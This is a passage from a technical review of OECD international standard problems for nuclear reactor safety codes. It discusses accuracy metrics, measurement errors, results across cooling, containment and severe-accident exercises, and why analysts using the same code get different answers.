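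The fix is to join each record to its mirror image, so that the ends meet. For the pressure in L2-5, this cut the summed amplitudes of the measured curve from 25.9 to 16.3, which by itself would raise AA by 59%. With mirroring, only four of the 14 calculations met the stricter limit for pressure, down from 11. The average total rose from 0.29 to 0.39, and the number of calculations below 0.4 fell from 13 to ten. The ranking hardly changed, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places, so it is more robust than the pass mark. Prošek and Mavko say that the mirrored version still needs its own acceptance limits.

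The same defect makes the pressure limit easier to meet where the pressure falls further. Prošek and Mavko cite a study of heavy-water reactor codes in which even the best blind calculation missed the limit, with an AA of 0.117. For the open calculations, the analysts switched to another measuring point, where the pressure started at about 120 atmospheres instead of 100. Most participants then met the limit, and the best had an AA of 0.074. Prošek and Mavko attribute this mainly to the larger drop in pressure.

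The weights depend partly on engineering judgement. Users of the method say they keep the weights fixed for all tests of the same class, so nobody can adjust them to favour a particular calculation. This makes comparisons consistent but does not show that the weights are right.

Critics sometimes describe the method as insensitive to shifts in time. More precisely, a delay does raise AA, but AA cannot distinguish it from an error in the shape of the curve. Take a single wave of period $T$ that the code reproduces perfectly but with a delay $\delta$. Then

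$$AA=2\left|\sin\frac{\pi\delta}{T}\right|$$

A calculation that lags the measurement by one sixth of a period has an AA of 1, the same as a flat line at zero. An analyst would regard the delayed calculation as nearly right and the flat line as useless.

To separate the two cases, Prošek and Mavko also calculate a version of AA, written $AA_M$, that compares only the sizes of the waves and ignores their timing. Their index is equivalent to

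$$I=\frac{AA}{AA_M}-1$$

and a large value indicates a shift. In L2-5, the measured break flow began 0.32 seconds after the start, whereas the calculated flows began immediately. For Gidropress's flow on the main side of the break, AA was 0.67 but $AA_M$ only 0.14, which gives an index of about 3.7. Most of the apparent error was therefore the short delay. The index flagged two other calculations as well. It missed the shift in the rest because the participants had supplied a value only every half second, which turned the sudden start into a gradual rise. Sparse data affected the pressure scores too, because the initial drop took only a tenth of a second.

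Noise in the measurement can also distort AA. The measured pressure drop across the steam generator oscillated so strongly that AA stayed near 1 for most calculations, however accurate they were otherwise. Prošek and Mavko recommend smoothing such a signal with a moving average before computing AA.

Other formulas give different grades to the same curves. Prošek and Mavko compared AA with a score based on squared errors and with a correlation coefficient. All three ranked the pressure curves in much the same order, but the two alternatives gave every curve a nearly perfect score, including one that was far above the AA limit.

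### When the measurement is wrong

All these comparisons treat the measured curve as the truth. Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011), in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*, note that the usual definition of a code's accuracy leaves out experimental error. They consider this reasonable in most cases because measurement error is much smaller than the difference between calculation and experiment.

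ISP-5 was an exception, with a recorded outflow of 1.39 times the water initially present. The organisers multiplied all the flow measurements by 0.72, or 1/1.39, which brings the total back to the initial amount. If the true flow was 0.72 times the recorded flow throughout, a perfect code would have been 28% below the raw data, giving an AA of 0.28, while a code that overpredicted the true flow by 39% would have matched the raw data, giving an AA of 0.

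The correction was necessary, but a single factor can only fix the total. Flow meters may well err by different amounts in water and in a steam-water mixture, so the corrected curve could still be too high at some moments and too low at others. Errors in the measured flow matter because ISP-5 showed that some codes needed calibration to predict the break flow accurately, and calibrating them against the raw data would have built the instruments' error into the codes.

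Measurement error can also change the ranking. Let $E$ be the summed amplitudes of the measurement error, divided by the denominator of AA. If that denominator is held fixed, replacing the recorded curve with the true one raises or lowers each score by at most $E$. The true curve would also change the denominator, but this scales every score by the same factor and doesn't affect the order. With $E$ = 0.1, two calculations that score 0.20 and 0.28 could be in the wrong order.

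Other early exercises had less dramatic faults. In ISP-8, nobody had calibrated the break nozzle for a mixture of steam and water. In ISP-9, the experimenters found two leaks after the test, although supporting analyses suggested that the effect was small. In ISP-10, the measurements differed greatly from one heated rod to the next, so a calculation for an average rod could agree with one sensor but not with the one beside it. The data given to participants can also contain errors. In CASP 1, the flow of mass and energy into the containment had large error bands, and every participant used it as input. An error in that flow would shift all the calculations in the same direction, so they could agree with each other but all differ from the measured pressure.

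Sometimes there is no measurement to compare with. In L2-5, instruments did not measure the total mass of water in the reactor circuit or the total amount of emergency water injected. The "experimental" curves for both were partly calculated, yet BEMUSE included them among the 18 that made up the score.

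## What the exercises found about accuracy and spread

Few standard problems have numerical scores like those for LOFT L2-5. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue describes most results in words, such as "reasonably well" or "not satisfactory", and rarely gives the highest and lowest predictions. Its entries still suggest that codes usually predict quantities that describe the whole system, such as the pressure in the reactor circuit, better than local ones, such as the density of the fluid in one pipe. They also suggest that the spread between submitted answers tends to grow where the physics is less well understood, for example when fuel melts or particles drift through a containment. Both tendencies have exceptions, some of which matter for safety.

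### Cooling systems

Three exercises at LOFT fit the pattern fairly well. ISP-9, with 11 institutions, and ISP-11, with 14, covered small breaks. ISP-13, with 11 institutions, covered the large break in test L2-5. In all three, most participants calculated the fall in reactor circuit pressure reasonably well, although in ISP-13 their calculated pressures were generally too low.

Participants in ISP-13 did worse on the flow through the break, which most of them overpredicted, as others had in ISP-4 and ISP-8 at Semiscale. Shared formulas may explain why the errors went in the same direction, since participants used versions of the RELAP code in all three exercises.

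A code can predict the pressure correctly even if it gets the break flow wrong. Once the hot water in the circuit starts to boil, the pressure stays close to the pressure at which water of that temperature boils, and falls only as fast as the water cools. An error in the outflow therefore shows up sooner in the predicted amount of water left. Local densities were also harder to predict than the pressure. In ISP-13, participants predicted the density adequately in the pipes that carry hot water away from the core, but their results scattered widely for the colder return pipes, one of which had the break.

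The rod temperatures in ISP-13 were partly right. Participants calculated well how fast the rods heated up, but not when water wetted them again. A heat balance for the cladding helps to explain this:

$$mc\,\frac{dT}{dt}=P-HA\,(T-T_{\text{fluid}})$$

Here $m$ and $c$ are the mass and specific heat of the cladding, $P$ is the heat that reaches it from the fuel, and $H$ and $A$ are the heat transfer coefficient and surface area. While steam surrounds the rod, $H$ is small and the heating rate depends mostly on $P$, which analysts know fairly well. When water touches the rod again, $H$ rises steeply, so calculating the temperature accurately depends on predicting when this happens.

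Calculations of the time of rewetting erred in both directions. Most calculations for ISP-8 had the rods rewetting unrealistically early. In ISP-15, a test in a Swedish model of a boiling water reactor, the calculated rods generally stayed dry too long, so no standard correction would have fixed both errors. Participants in ISP-11 got the time of rewetting right, but they knew the measurements beforehand.

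An error in temperature can also make the next step of an analysis inaccurate. In ISP-14, participants had to calculate how the cladding of four rods in a 48-rod bundle would swell and burst. The organisers supplied the coolant flow and heat transfer coefficients so that participants could concentrate on the cladding. This did not fully work, because predicting a burst requires a very accurate temperature at the burst location, and the codes did not calculate temperature accurately enough. The way the experimenters had mounted the temperature sensors also affected the local deformation.

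### Pressure and gas distribution in containments

Two exercises on broken pipes used HDR, a former German reactor whose containment has a volume of 11,000 cubic metres and about 70 compartments. Ten institutions took part in ISP-16, an open exercise, and the organisers considered the results satisfactory. ISP-23 was blind and had 15 institutions. Their predictions for the first moments after the break varied considerably, especially for pressure differences between compartments, but their predictions of long-term pressure agreed well with the measurements. The organisers concluded that CSNI needed no further containment exercises on loss-of-coolant accidents and should turn to severe accidents.

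There is a simple reason why the long-term pressure is easier to predict. Once gas has had time to flow between compartments, the pressure $p$ is nearly the same everywhere. If the gas behaves as an ideal gas, a compartment of volume $V_i$ holds the energy $pV_i/(\gamma-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the gas's two specific heats. Adding up the compartments gives

$$p=\frac{(\gamma-1)\,U}{V}$$

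where $U$ is the total energy of the gas and $V$ the total volume. The formula contains nothing about which compartments are hot. A code can therefore put heat, steam or hydrogen in the wrong places and still calculate the right pressure, as long as it gets the total energy right. In the first moments, the pressure has not yet evened out, and this advantage is missing.

ISP-29 used HDR again, this time to study hydrogen. The experimenters simulated a small break for more than 12 hours before releasing a mixture of helium and hydrogen. Ten institutions calculated the test with five codes. Their predictions of local hydrogen and steam concentrations varied considerably, and the models generally underestimated how strongly the atmosphere settled into layers of different temperature. Some pressure predictions were also wrong, probably because the codes miscalculated how much heat the walls absorbed,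 and therefore $U$ in the formula above.

Layering matters because hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations above about 4%. If a containment holds 3% hydrogen on average, a code that predicts perfect mixing would show no danger. But if all the hydrogen collects in the top quarter, the concentration there is 12%. A code can predict the total pressure well and still miss this layering.

ISP-35 used a Japanese model containment with 25 compartments and water sprays, and helium in place of hydrogen. The 12 institutions in its blind phase reproduced the main features of the mixing. But the sprays stirred the gas, and a well-mixed atmosphere is easier to predict than a layered one. The specification also defined helium concentration in a way that didn't match how the instruments measured it. In *CONTAIN assessment of the NUPEC mixing experiments. Supplement 1*, Stamps therefore recalculated the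 concentrations as shares of the gas excluding steam, to match the measurements. In a mixture of 10% helium, 40% steam and 50% air, helium makes up 10% of the whole but 17% of the dry gas, so two analysts could report quite different figures for the same calculation.

*International Standard Problem on containment thermal-hydraulics ISP47* (Studer, Magnaud and colleagues, 2006) reports that predictions in the earlier containment exercises were generally unsatisfactory. CSNI therefore started ISP-47 in 1999, with new facilities and better instruments. *International Standard Problem ISP-47 on Containment Thermal-hydraulics* (Allelein, Fischer and colleagues, 2007) reports that 19 organisations from 14 countries contributed experiments, reviews or calculations with 12 codes. Some were lumped-parameter codes, which treat a compartment as one or a few well-mixed volumes. Others used computational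 fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the space into a fine grid and calculates the flow in much more detail.

The exercise became harder in steps. The first facility, TOSQAN, was a simple vessel of seven cubic metres, and participants knew the results. They predicted the steady states well but often missed the changes between them. *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-47 on containment thermal-hydraulics*, a paper on the TOSQAN part, adds that codes could reproduce a change but get its timing or size wrong. Most lumped-parameter codes got only the final gas concentrations right.

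The second facility, MISTRA, was about 14 times larger, and the calculations were blind. All the codes predicted the total pressure rather well. Some also predicted the gas temperatures well, but others were far off, mainly because they overestimated the steam temperature. These errors had little effect on the calculated helium concentrations. Most codes reproduced the concentrations well, which shows that local quantities are not always hard to predict.

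The third facility, ThAI, had several compartments. The organisers injected helium and steam at different heights, and participants submitted blind, partly blind and open calculations. Most calculations underestimated the layering. In the hardest phase, steam entered through a low nozzle while the light gas stayed in a layer above, and most codes of both kinds failed to predict that the layer would persist. Only two lumped-parameter models predicted this in blind calculations.

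The CFD codes had no clear advantage, even though they calculate the flow in more detail. Lumped-parameter codes produced both the best and the worst predictions, depending heavily on how the analyst divided the space (the nodalisation). Allelein and colleagues attribute the two successes to the nodalisation and to how the models treated gas drawn in by the jet, though two successes among many attempts could partly be luck. They recommend using lumped-parameter codes for general analysis and CFD for accidents where local detail matters, and testing any code against the ISP-47 data before using it to assess hydrogen in a plant.

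After hydrogen spreads, it may burn, and ISP-49 studied this combustion. It used the German THAI and French ENACCEF facilities, which differ completely in shape and gas mixture, so a model adjusted to fit a flame in one would not automatically fit a flame in the other. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ISP-49 on Hydrogen Combustion* (2011) lists ranking the existing models and identifying gaps in knowledge among the exercise's aims.

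### Damaged fuel and hydrogen production

Most of the hydrogen in these accidents comes from the cladding, whose main component is zirconium. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam:

$$\mathrm{Zr+2H_2O\rightarrow ZrO_2+2H_2+heat}$$

The oxide forms a layer that slows the reaction. In a common model, the thickness $\delta$ of this layer follows

$$\frac{d(\delta^2)}{dt}=K_0\,e^{-B/T}$$

where $K_0$ and $B$ are constants from laboratory tests and $T$ is the absolute temperature. With $B$ at 20,000 K, which is a realistic size, a calculated temperature of 1,530 K instead of 1,500 K raises the right-hand side by about 30%. The extra reaction then releases more heat, which raises the temperature further. A small early error can therefore become a large one.

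ISP-31 and ISP-36 roughly followed this pattern. In these two blind exercises at the German CORA facility, the experimenters heated a bundle until it began to melt. Participants predicted the initial heating quite well, but were less accurate about when oxidation would make the temperature rise sharply. In ISP-31, they overpredicted the hydrogen from the heating phase and generally could not predict the burst of hydrogen when water entered the hot bundle. In ISP-36, several codes did not properly model the oxidation of steel and boron carbide, which also produces hydrogen. Participants in ISP-31 predicted fairly well where molten material would finally block the bundle, although this is a local result, unlike the total amount of hydrogen.

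In ISP-28, at the French Phebus facility, an error in the specification pushed calculations in the same direction. The organisers underestimated how much the pressure in the test affected heat conduction through the insulation around the bundle. Participants who used the specified values calculated too little heat loss, which made their calculated rod temperatures too high.

The clearest numbers come from ISP-45, an exercise on flooding an overheated bundle with cold water. *Comparison and Interpretation Report of the OECD International Standard Problem No. 45* (Hering, Homann and colleagues, 2002) compared blind calculations from 21 participants in 15 countries, who used eight code systems. The experiment, QUENCH-06, took place in Karlsruhe in December 2000. The oxide layers were thick enough to protect the cladding, and the flooding did not release a massive amount of hydrogen.

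Before flooding began, most participants' predictions of total hydrogen lay within a band of ±15%. Afterwards the band was ±40%, so the highest prediction in it could be 2.3 times the lowest, compared with 1.35 times before. This band covers only what Hering and colleagues call the mainstream. One group far outside it overestimated the hydrogen by a factor of five, having switched on an option in the code SCDAPSIM that assumes the oxide shatters and exposes fresh metal.

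Hering and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that they had to check each calculation's energy balance before they could interpret its other results. An error in the energy balance can go unnoticed in a plot of temperatures, as the missing water in one of the BEMUSE calculations could. In the open phase, the spread in calculated hydrogen fell significantly, and some participants corrected errors or improved their codes. But only ten participants submitted new results, mainly because the others lacked staff or time, so some of the improvement may come from the change in who took part.

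ISP-46 used the Phebus experiment FPT1 to cover a severe accident from the first fuel damage to the behaviour of radioactive material in the containment. Thirty-three organisations took part. In *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, Clément, Haste and colleagues report 47 basic calculations with 15 codes, plus 21 in which participants tried to give their best estimate. Most participants calculated the fuel temperatures and hydrogen production well, so codes can accurately predict some quantities even in a severe accident.

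Participants could also match the core's final state by choosing a suitable temperature for the fuel to slump at. Clément and colleagues warn that this temperature probably doesn't suit every plant study and recommend varying it.

The codes predicted well how much of the released radioactive material would stay in the reactor circuit, but not where it would deposit. They underestimated deposits in the space above the core and overestimated those in the steam generator, and these errors partly cancelled in the total. The total may be enough to estimate what escapes from the circuit, but it would be a poor guide if a later event disturbed the deposits in one place.

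In ISP-39, the experimenters dropped 125 kg of molten uranium and zirconium oxide into a pool of water two metres deep. The 13 institutions knew the results, yet even their calculated vessel pressures were generally too low. The organisers suspected that the codes divided the heat wrongly between the water and the steam. They judged the scatter "not yet acceptable" for an open exercise.

### Airborne particles and iodine

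Calculations in ISP-37 differed by up to a factor of a hundred, the largest spread in the catalogue. The 22 institutions mostly overestimated the concentrations of airborne particles. The organisers blamed the thermal part of the codes, which calculates humidity, condensation and gas flow, more than the models of the particles themselves.

A rough estimate shows how a modest error in humidity can grow. Suppose that particles settle at speed $v$ in a well-mixed room of height $h$. Their concentration then falls as

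$$C(t)=C_0\,e^{-vt/h}$$

The particles in ISP-37 absorbed water from the air, so they grew larger in damp air. If a material absorbs $r/(1-r)$ times its own volume of water at relative humidity $r$, each wet particle has five times the volume at 99% humidity that it has at 95%. Settling speed grows with the square of the diameter, so the particle falls about three times as fast. By the time the concentration has dropped to a tenth of its initial value at 95% humidity, it has dropped to about a thousandth at 99%, a difference of about a factor of 80. The humidity measurements in ISP-37 had large uncertainties, which made this kind of error hard to trace.

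In ISP-40, 15 institutions calculated how particles settle in a pipe and how a faster gas flow later lifts them off. The calculations tended to overpredict the amount deposited. The organisers judged the available models of the lifting process inadequate, partly because these models need the physical state of the deposit as an input, as well as its mass.

ISP-41 dealt with iodine, which matters because some of its isotopes are radioactive and it can pass from water into the air. The experimenters deliberately kept the setup simple, using a steel vessel with 25 litres of water and 220 litres of gas, a radiation source, and no added organic material. Radiation drives chemical reactions in the water, and they changed the water's acidity in steps to see how much iodine escaped into the gas.

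The organisers required a calculation to reproduce the iodine in the gas within a factor of ten and the iodine in the water within 20%. Three of the nine submissions met both criteria when participants chose their own inputs. In a second round, all participants used the same rate constants for how iodine sticks to surfaces and moves between water and gas, and four of the nine submissions passed. The shared constants probably helped so little because they did not cover the chemistry in the water, which the organisers ranked as the most important influence. The organisers still concluded that all the codes could reproduce the experiment reasonably well under these restricted conditions, which is a generous reading given that more than half of the submissions failed.

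### How far the pattern holds

The remaining results in the catalogue mostly fit the first half of the pattern, about whole-system and local quantities. The table lists nine of them.

| Exercise | Subject | Participation | Better predicted | Worse predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-8, blind | LOCA in a small model | 9 institutions | Pressure | Break flow, rewetting |
| ISP-12, open | Small break, boiling water reactor | 8 institutions | Pressure until relief valves opened | Break flow, rod temperatures |
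| ISP-15, blind | Medium break, boiling water reactor | 7 institutions | Sequence of events | Dryout, rewetting |
| ISP-18, blind | Small break, pressurised water reactor | 25 institutions | Overall behaviour | Distribution of water and heat |
| ISP-21, blind | Small break, boiling water reactor | 5 institutions | Water level rise, late pressure rise | Rate of pressure fall, dryout |
| ISP-24, blind | Hot metal on concrete | 8 institutions | Concrete erosion, by some codes | Metal temperature, effect of zirconium |
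| ISP-30, open | Molten core on concrete | 7 institutions | General trends | Melt temperature, burnable gas |
| ISP-33, blind then open | Natural circulation, Russian design | 15 institutions | Overall course | Stalled flow, time of core heating |
| ISP-38, open | Lost cooling during shutdown | 24 submissions | General course | Size of the main effects |

The exceptions arise because pressure is easy to predict when it depends on a total that the code gets right, but hard when it depends on an uncertain exchange of heat. In ISP-9 and ISP-11, participants predicted the pressure well in the reactor circuit but poorly on the far side of the steam generators. The low pressures in ISP-39 and some of the errors in ISP-29 also came from the exchange of heat. In ISP-21, the poorly predicted results included the rate at which the pressure fell. That facility had only 1/2,200 of a plant's volume, and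 its heat losses and small size caused untypical effects.

The evidence is weaker for the second half of the pattern, that spread grows as the physics becomes less familiar. The hundredfold spread in ISP-37 seems to come largely from humidity and gas flow, both familiar subjects. Small errors in these compounded through the calculation. Hydrogen production involves harder physics, yet participants calculated it well in ISP-46, and in ISP-45 most of their hydrogen totals stayed within a ±15% band until the flooding.

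The exercises are also hard to compare because organisers accept larger errors in some quantities than in others. In ISP-41, a predicted gas concentration could be wrong by a factor of nine and still pass, whereas a cladding temperature wrong by the same factor would be absurd. A verdict of "reasonable" therefore doesn't mean the same level of accuracy in every entry.

Having more participants also makes the spread look wider. If calculations scatter around their average in a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five participants and 3.9 with 25. ISP-18 would therefore show a gap about 1.7 times as wide as ISP-21's even if its participants were equally consistent. Reports could avoid this by giving the standard deviation or the range of the middle half of the results, as long as they also showed the outliers.

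More detailed models have not reliably produced better predictions. ISP-47 is one example, and the seismic problem of 1996 is another. Participants in the 1996 problem submitted 47 analyses of a concrete wall on a shaking table. The organisers found that simplified models did no worse than the far more demanding finite-element method, which divides the wall into many small pieces. They added that a simplified model still needs a realistic description of how damaged concrete behaves when the load reverses.

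### The series since ISP-50

CSNI seems to have stopped numbering new standard problems after ISP-50, but it has continued to organise comparisons of calculations. The Nuclear Energy Agency index for 2026 includes CASH, a benchmark on how concrete shear walls withstand earthquakes stronger than they were designed for. The 1996 seismic problem covered a similar subject. Other recent entries report on experimental projects whose work is shared among several countries.

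Containment comparisons are now called benchmarks too. A report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2016) describes a benchmark with the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland that tested how well CFD and containment codes predict the important processes after a severe accident. In a more recent CFD benchmark, a jet of gas met an obstruction below a layer of helium. This benchmark had a blind phase followed by an open one, as many standard problems did. Between the two, the organisers supplied data from simpler tests without helium so that participants could check their models step by step. This brought some progress, but large discrepancies remained that nobody could easily trace to a particular model or grid.

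So at least some blind comparisons are now called "benchmarks". The index titles don't show which exercises were blind, so it is unclear from them whether most blind work has moved to benchmarks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a parallel series, called international collaborative standard problems, which usually combine an experiment on an important phenomenon with code calculations of it. The IAEA has also reused QUENCH-06, the experiment from the CSNI's older ISP-45, as the basis of a research project whose final report is *Advancing the State of the Practice in Uncertainty and Sensitivity Methodologies*.

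Code developers also use the old experiments. Years after ISP-47 ended, Chae, Kelm and Paladino (2024) tested a newer CFD code against the TOSQAN data in *Analyses of International Standard Problem ISP-47 TOSQAN experiment with containmentFOAM*.

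## Why analysts using the same code get different answers

Several participants in a standard problem often used the same code, yet their results could differ widely. CSNI defines these user effects as any differences between calculations that use the same code version and specifications (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction*, 1998).

This definition covers more than mistakes. If two experienced analysts divide a reactor vessel into cells in different but sensible ways and get different temperatures, that is a user effect. The definition also covers differences caused by a vague specification, such as when analysts receive no figure for a heat loss and make different estimates. But a mistake that every analyst makes in the same way is not a user effect, however far it moves the results from the measurement, because it produces no difference between the calculations.

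ISP-6, completed in 1978, is the earliest exercise for which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue names the users as the reason the same code gave different results. The experimenters let steam escape from a vessel almost 12 metres tall, about two thirds full of hot water, to imitate a broken steam line in a boiling water reactor. Twelve institutions calculated the water level, outflow, pressure and temperatures. They already knew the measurements, but agreement still depended on the multiplier each participant chose for the outflow. *Comparative analysis of the International Standard Problem 8 calculations*, on an exercise completed a year later, also discusses how much the user affected the results.

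The term "user effect" came later, originating in D'Auria (1990), *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, according to the University of Pisa's record of the paper. D'Auria presented it to a CSNI task group in Paris in June 1990, and CSNI dates its own discussions of the problem from 1991. Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke (1993) analysed several cases in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*. They noted that none of the methods proposed for judging the accuracy and uncertainty of codes dealt directly with the user's influence. They also found that some of what people called user effects had other causes.

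### Where the analyst has to choose

The agency's 1998 report lists eight main sources of user effects. The first is nodalisation, the way the analyst divides the system into cells. System codes mostly calculate flow in one direction along a channel, so the analyst has to represent a three-dimensional vessel as a network of channels. The analyst also chooses the cell size, ideally small enough that shrinking the cells further would not change the result.

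*Relevant Results Obtained in the Analysis of LOBI/MOD2 Natural Circulation Experiment A2-77A* (D'Auria and Galassi, 1992) gives an example from LOBI, a model of a German pressurised water reactor at about 1/700 scale. Analysts usually represent the many U-shaped tubes in a steam generator as one large tube. The LOBI data suggested that some tubes were blocked while steam and water moved through others, which one tube cannot reproduce. Replacing the single tube with two of different heights hardly changed the result, but the two tubes behaved very differently when D'Auria and Galassi varied the loss coefficients, which set how much pressure the fluid loses on entering each tube. A one-dimensional model gives the analyst no basis for choosing those values. *The Effect of Code User and Boundary Conditions on RELAP Calculations* (Khedr, Adorni and D'Auria, 2005) also uses two nodalisations,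 in this case of a research reactor, to study the user effect.

Analysts also choose among the models and correlations that a code offers. In ISP-24, on molten metal and concrete, participants with the same code got considerably different results, and the organisers attributed this to the choice of options. A single option explains the outlying hydrogen results in ISP-45.

Analysts also have to make choices about the facility itself, such as its heat losses and small bypass flows. In LOBI test A2-77A, the heaters supplied 183 kW, of which about 60 kW escaped through the walls. That left about 123 kW for the steam generators to remove. The experimenters knew the heat loss only to within 10 kW at best, which made the 123 kW uncertain by at least 8%, so each analyst had to choose which value to use.

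The analyst also has to describe components such as pumps, valves and steam separators, sometimes by extrapolating from smaller devices. For A2-77A, the experimenters put an extra obstruction in one loop to help imitate the resistance of a stopped pump. They found that its loss coefficient fell from 73 to 65 as the flow increased, but they measured this in water at room temperature, and the test ran at around 300 °C. An analyst who enters a single constant has to pick a value from that range or extrapolate to the test conditions.

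Before the simulated accident begins, the simulation should settle into a steady state that matches the specified initial conditions. If it is still drifting when the accident starts, the drift mixes with the accident's effects. Participants can also use the initial conditions incorrectly, and the ISP-15 organisers attributed part of the disagreement with the measurements to this error.

Material properties are another source, especially those of the narrow gas gap between the fuel and its cladding. ISP-19, on swelling fuel rods, raised questions about the width of this gap and how well it conducts heat. The temperature drop across the gap is

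$$\Delta T=\frac{q}{h_{\text{gap}}}$$

where $q$ is the heat flow per square metre and $h_{\text{gap}}$ the conductance of the gap. At 500 kW per square metre, a conductance of 10 kW per square metre and kelvin gives a drop of 50 K, and half that conductance gives 100 K. The second analyst's fuel starts the accident hotter and has more heat to pass to the cladding.

Codes usually adjust the time step themselves, but users can override this, which changes the answer with some numerical methods. Suppose a hot object cools so that its excess temperature $\theta$ follows $d\theta/dt=-\theta/\tau$. The simplest method multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\Delta t/\tau$ at every step. If a period of length $\tau$ is divided into two steps, 25% of the original excess remains at the end. With ten steps, 35% remains, and the exact answer is 37%. Time steps and nodalisation also interact, because methods of this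 kind often require a shorter step when the cells are smaller. The organisers of ISP-6 recommended studying the two together.

The last source is input errors, which some participants in ISP-15 found and corrected after the blind phase. A code's automatic checks can reject inconsistent numbers, but not a wrong number that looks plausible. For example, the pipes of LOBI's smaller loop had an inner diameter of 46.1 mm. If an analyst typed 64.1 instead, the flow area would be almost twice as large, and the calculation could still run.

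### Computers and compilers

The same input deck can also give different results on different computers. A compiler translates the code's source text into instructions for a particular machine, and two compilers may order the arithmetic differently. The order matters because computers round each result to a limited number of digits. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

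Such differences usually stay in the last digits, but they can grow if a code switches formulas when a quantity crosses a threshold, such as the steam content at which one flow pattern changes to another. One machine may then switch a time step earlier than the other, and the two calculations continue from different states.

*Compiler Issues Associated with Safety-Related Software* (Feinauer, 1991) compared the results of three safety codes on an IBM and a CYBER computer, using various compiler options. In 1998, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency still considered the influence of computers and compilers "non-negligible", even for very recent code versions.

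Taken literally, CSNI's definition includes these differences, since the code version and specifications are the same. The 1998 report inconsistently lists computer and compiler effects both as a cause of error separate from the user effect and as a reason for the user effect. It does the same with nodalisation and input mistakes. For diagnosis, it is better to keep compiler effects separate because they are easy to isolate. If the same input deck gives different answers on two machines, the analyst's choices cannot be the reason.

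### What the standard problems showed

ISP-22, a loss-of-feedwater test at the Italian SPES facility, involved eight codes and blind predictions from 17 institutions. The organisers identified user problems, particularly in how analysts divided the facility into computational cells (nodalisation). But participants had also received a poor description of the heat losses, and the codes could match the measured circulation of water inside the steam generators only after tuning. RELAP4 was unsuitable for this test because it assumes that steam and water have the same temperature, which is wrong when cold water enters. The poor predictions therefore had at least three causes, and the analysts were responsible for only some of them.

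ISP-25 offers a closer comparison, because seven institutions used only two codes, RELAP5/MOD2 and TRAC-PF1. The experiment, at the British ACHILLES facility, concerned the moment in a large-break LOCA when the accumulators run out of water and the nitrogen that drove it out follows into the circuit. The nitrogen pushes a surge of water into the core. The blind predictions scattered widely, even between participants with similar versions of the same code. ("Similar" is weaker than CSNI's definition requires, so changes between versions may explain some of the scatter.)

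The codes had difficulty with nitrogen, which does not condense as steam does, and participants used various options to partly get around this. The loss coefficients they assumed were also decisive. Calculations improved in the open phase, mostly because participants handled the nitrogen better, but only three institutions took part in that phase.

ISP-26, the small-break test at a Japanese facility, was open from the start. Most of the 18 participating institutions used RELAP5/MOD2. The organisers found that choices in preparing the input deck significantly affected the results of participants using the same code version. The host, the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, then ran its own calculations to find out why the RELAP5/MOD2 results scattered. It traced the main weakness to the code's model of the drag between steam and water, at the junctions between cells and at the break, in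 combination with how participants had divided the facility into cells (their nodalisations). Placing a junction differently therefore changed the error from the drag model, and attributing that part of the scatter to the analyst or the code alone would be misleading.

ISP-27 was the largest of these comparisons, with 28 blind and 20 open calculations of a small break at the French BETHSY facility. In the scenario, the emergency high-pressure water injection pumps were unavailable and the operators responded late. Some calculations predicted the overall behaviour well, but calculations using the same code, such as RELAP5/MOD2, gave widely different results. Participants had trouble calculating the break flow even though they knew the nozzle's characteristics.

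The open calculations were generally better. *Break modeling for RELAP5 analyses of ISP-27 Bethsy* reports that the analysts significantly improved their results by changing how they modelled the break, though by then they knew the experimental data.

Earlier exercises had produced similar findings. In ISP-18, which also used LOBI, the organisers found that users had a large effect on the results even when they ran the same code version. In ISP-23, on a pipe break inside a containment, participants with more experience of similar tasks tended to make better predictions, which suggests that the differences reflect skill as well as arbitrary choices.

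### Six calculations of one LOBI test

Comparison reports mostly describe user effects in words, but for LOBI test A2-77A there are also numbers for the analysts' choices. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions*, a 1990 conference paper by D'Auria, Galassi and Lombardi, describes how six teams independently calculated the test with five codes. The University of Pisa and the British laboratory at Winfrith both used RELAP5/MOD2. Teams in Paris, Grenoble, Garching and Ispra used TRAC, CATHARE, ATHLET and a European version of the older RELAP5/MOD1.

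The pumps were off during the test, and natural circulation carried the heat away. Hot water rose from the core, released its heat in the steam generators and sank back. The experimenters drained the circuit in small steps and let it settle after each one. As the water level fell, steam began to flow with the water. Later, only steam rose into the steam generator tubes, where it condensed and ran back as water. The experimenters stopped when the top of the core dried out, with 52% of the water left.

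D'Auria and Galassi compared the input decks and the steady states that the teams calculated before the draining began. The table shows four of the quantities they compared. One of LOBI's loops represents three loops of the real plant, and the other represents a single loop.

| Quantity | Range across teams | Pisa | Winfrith | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the reactor circuit, m³ | 0.522–0.527 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 |
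| Loss coefficient where the triple loop meets the vessel | 1.85–68 | 32.2 | 1.85 | not given |
| Water in the triple loop's steam generator, kg | 228–392 | 392 | 360 | 359.5 |
| Water in the single loop's steam generator, kg | 77–144 | 144 | 144 | 133 |

The teams agreed on the volume to within about 1%, because they could calculate it from drawings. Their loss coefficients differed by up to a factor of 37, and the Pisa and Winfrith values differed by a factor of 17. Some of this gap may come from convention, because a loss coefficient depends on the cross-section at which the analyst takes the velocity. But there is no theory for calculating these coefficients for every shape in a plant. D'Auria and Galassi call them "magic numbers" that have to make up for deficiencies in the code's other models.

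All the chosen values gave reasonable agreement with the measured steady state. The physics of natural circulation helps to explain how this is possible. The pressure that drives the flow comes from the difference in density between hot and cold water, which is proportional to the heating power $Q$ divided by the mass flow $W$. Friction and other losses grow roughly as $RW^2$, where $R$ is the total resistance of the loop. When the two balance,

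$$\frac{Q}{W}\propto RW^2\qquad\text{so}\qquad W\propto\left(\frac{Q}{R}\right)^{1/3}$$

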